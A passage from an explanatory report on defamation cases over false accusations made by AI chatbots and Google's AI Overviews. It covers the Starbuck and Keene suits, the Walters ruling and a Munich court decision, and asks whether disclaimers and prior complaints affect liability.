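| Harm | Fear of attacks on him and his family | Tennessee law requires more | Distress is enough under either Delaware or Tennessee law |

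Google relied on Walters, but Adams distinguished that case because Cason had ruled after seeing evidence about the warnings and about Riehl. Delaware law also does not require proof that a recipient believed the statement, a requirement that had helped OpenAI in Walters.

Two of Starbuck's most striking allegations, the user count and the confession, rest on answers from the chatbot he accuses of inventing facts. A model's weights don't record who has read its output or what motivated its developers. Unless Google's product could look these things up, both answers are probably just plausible replies to leading questions. Adams accepted them only as possibilities. Google's logs would be much better evidence, and they may become available in the next stage of the case.

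The alleged statements also contain some clues to the cause. The sexual allegations change from answer to answer. One mentions at least eight women, another several women in the music industry, and a third a teenager in a youth group. The details would probably have been more consistent if the model had copied a single false article, but different prompts could also explain the variation. The claim about the Capitol riot, by contrast, appears four times. Starbuck had already sued Meta because its chatbot made the same claim. He later dropped the case, but news about it had linked his name to the riot. Google's model may have learned or retrieved the association from reports that the claim was false, though nobody has shown that it did.

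PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that the issues mostly concerned errors in Bard, an earlier chatbot, which the company had addressed in 2023. Bard had allegedly linked Starbuck to a white supremacist, and he had complained publicly at the time. But he is suing over the statements from 2025, so the Bard episode matters only as possible evidence of what Google knew.

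### Keene v. Google

James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, is suing Google over AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. He alleges that in May 2025 they described him as serving a life sentence without parole and cited a Wikipedia article that contained no such claim. Another answer described him as serving life for murdering three women.

Keene's life is the subject of the television series "Black Bird", in which he tries to get a suspected serial killer to confess. Articles about the series discuss both men, so the summaries may have attributed one man's crimes to the other, much as Copilot attributed defendants' crimes to Bernklau. The case has not yet established how the error arose.

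In September 2026, Thomas Durkin, a federal judge in Illinois, let part of Keene's lawsuit against Google proceed. Google had argued that its summaries were starting points for research, not statements of fact, and pointed to a notice that AI "may include mistakes". Durkin treated whether the notice was present as a disputed fact, so the notice could not end the case at that stage. Keene must prove actual malice because the court regards him as a limited public figure, someone treated as a public figure only on certain subjects.

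Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes the amended complaint that Keene filed on October 14. He alleges that he sent Google two complaints in late May 2025 and another after June 27, and that the company apologised privately for an unknown error by its AI. He also alleges that on June 15, 2026, an AI Overview again stated that he had received a life sentence. Google had not responded to the amended complaint when Bot Mutiny published its report on October 15.

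Other statements in the amended complaint differ from the original error. Three summaries from July to September 2026 called Keene a "drug/gun dealer", a "drug-dealing kingpin" and someone imprisoned for a "marijuana and weapons conspiracy". He denies ever selling guns, facing weapons charges or being a kingpin. These statements may also be false, but Google would not have known that from his 2025 complaints alone, which were about a life sentence. The June 2026 statement is stronger evidence of repetition after notice.

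### Whether a warning changes the meaning of a sentence

Those who deny that a chatbot's output is a statement of fact argue mainly from what its readers know. In its terms, OpenAI tells users not to treat output as a "sole source of truth" and to check it for accuracy. A reader who has seen a model invent things, and has just learned that it can't open the relevant document, has good reason to doubt its summary. On this view, the output is closer to an unverified lead than to a newspaper report. A developer would also find it hard to offer a general-purpose chatbot if it had to pay damages for every false sentence, whatever precautions it took.

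Walters replied that OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a research tool, and research tools are not works of fiction. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* quotes his brief, in which he argued that, at a minimum, a jury should decide how users understand the answers. An American Enterprise Institute analysis objects more broadly that if warnings turn every output into something other than a factual claim, nobody can win a defamation case against an AI company that displays enough of them.

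In 2026, a Munich court found Google responsible for false statements in its AI Overview, in a case about companies instead of people. When users searched for a German publisher together with the word "scam", the overview answered that the company was known for dubious practices. *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results* reports that the system had confused the publisher with other companies. Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that the overview was a "self-contained statement" and that nothing in it suggested it was unreliable, according to Connor, a Deutsche Welle journalist. Google said it would appeal, so the ruling is not final.

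Both courts asked how a reader would understand the text, which is not determined by how a model selects its tokens. A weather forecast gives a probability for a particular day, but a chatbot usually prints "was convicted of fraud" without one, and the notice below it is the same whether the sentence is true or invented. If 97% of a system's statements about people are true, a reader who knows this has reason to believe any one of them despite the standard notice. As models improve, the notice becomes less of a reason for doubt. Tedone makes a similar point, that courts may give disclaimers less weight as people come to trust AI more.

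The warnings in Walters were stronger than a standard notice because some of them concerned the document Riehl had asked about. That part of the ruling is persuasive, but it gives much less support to a company whose only warning is a line of small print under every answer.

Readers can also do harm without believing an accusation. An employer who thinks there is a 10% chance that an applicant abused a child may choose someone else. Holmen told the BBC that "some think that there is no smoke without fire". Cason's reasoning applies to a journalist who checks a claim before using it, but not to an employer who rejects an applicant without checking.

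### False statements that return after a complaint

Before anyone complains, a developer can argue that it could not have known its model would accuse a particular person of a particular crime. This argument helped OpenAI against Walters, who had not asked for a retraction. It becomes weaker once the company has received a letter identifying the false statement. Both Starbuck and Keene therefore base their claims of actual malice largely on such notice.

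The Munich case is the best evidence so far that an error can return, because it comes from a court's record and not just from one side's complaint. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that a search on February 10, 2026, after the publishers had sent Google a formal legal warning, produced an answer similar in substance to the earlier ones. The court ordered Google to stop making the false claims.

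A product may repeat a false statement about someone even after the company has investigated a complaint, because generated answers are hard to check. Suppose a false accusation appears in 1% of answers about a person. An employee who checks by asking the question 20 times has an 82% chance of never seeing it, and may conclude that the problem is gone. If 10,000 people then ask the same question, about 100 will read the accusation. To test a fix properly, the company would have to ask many more times, in different wordings, and repeat the test whenever it changed the model or the search system.
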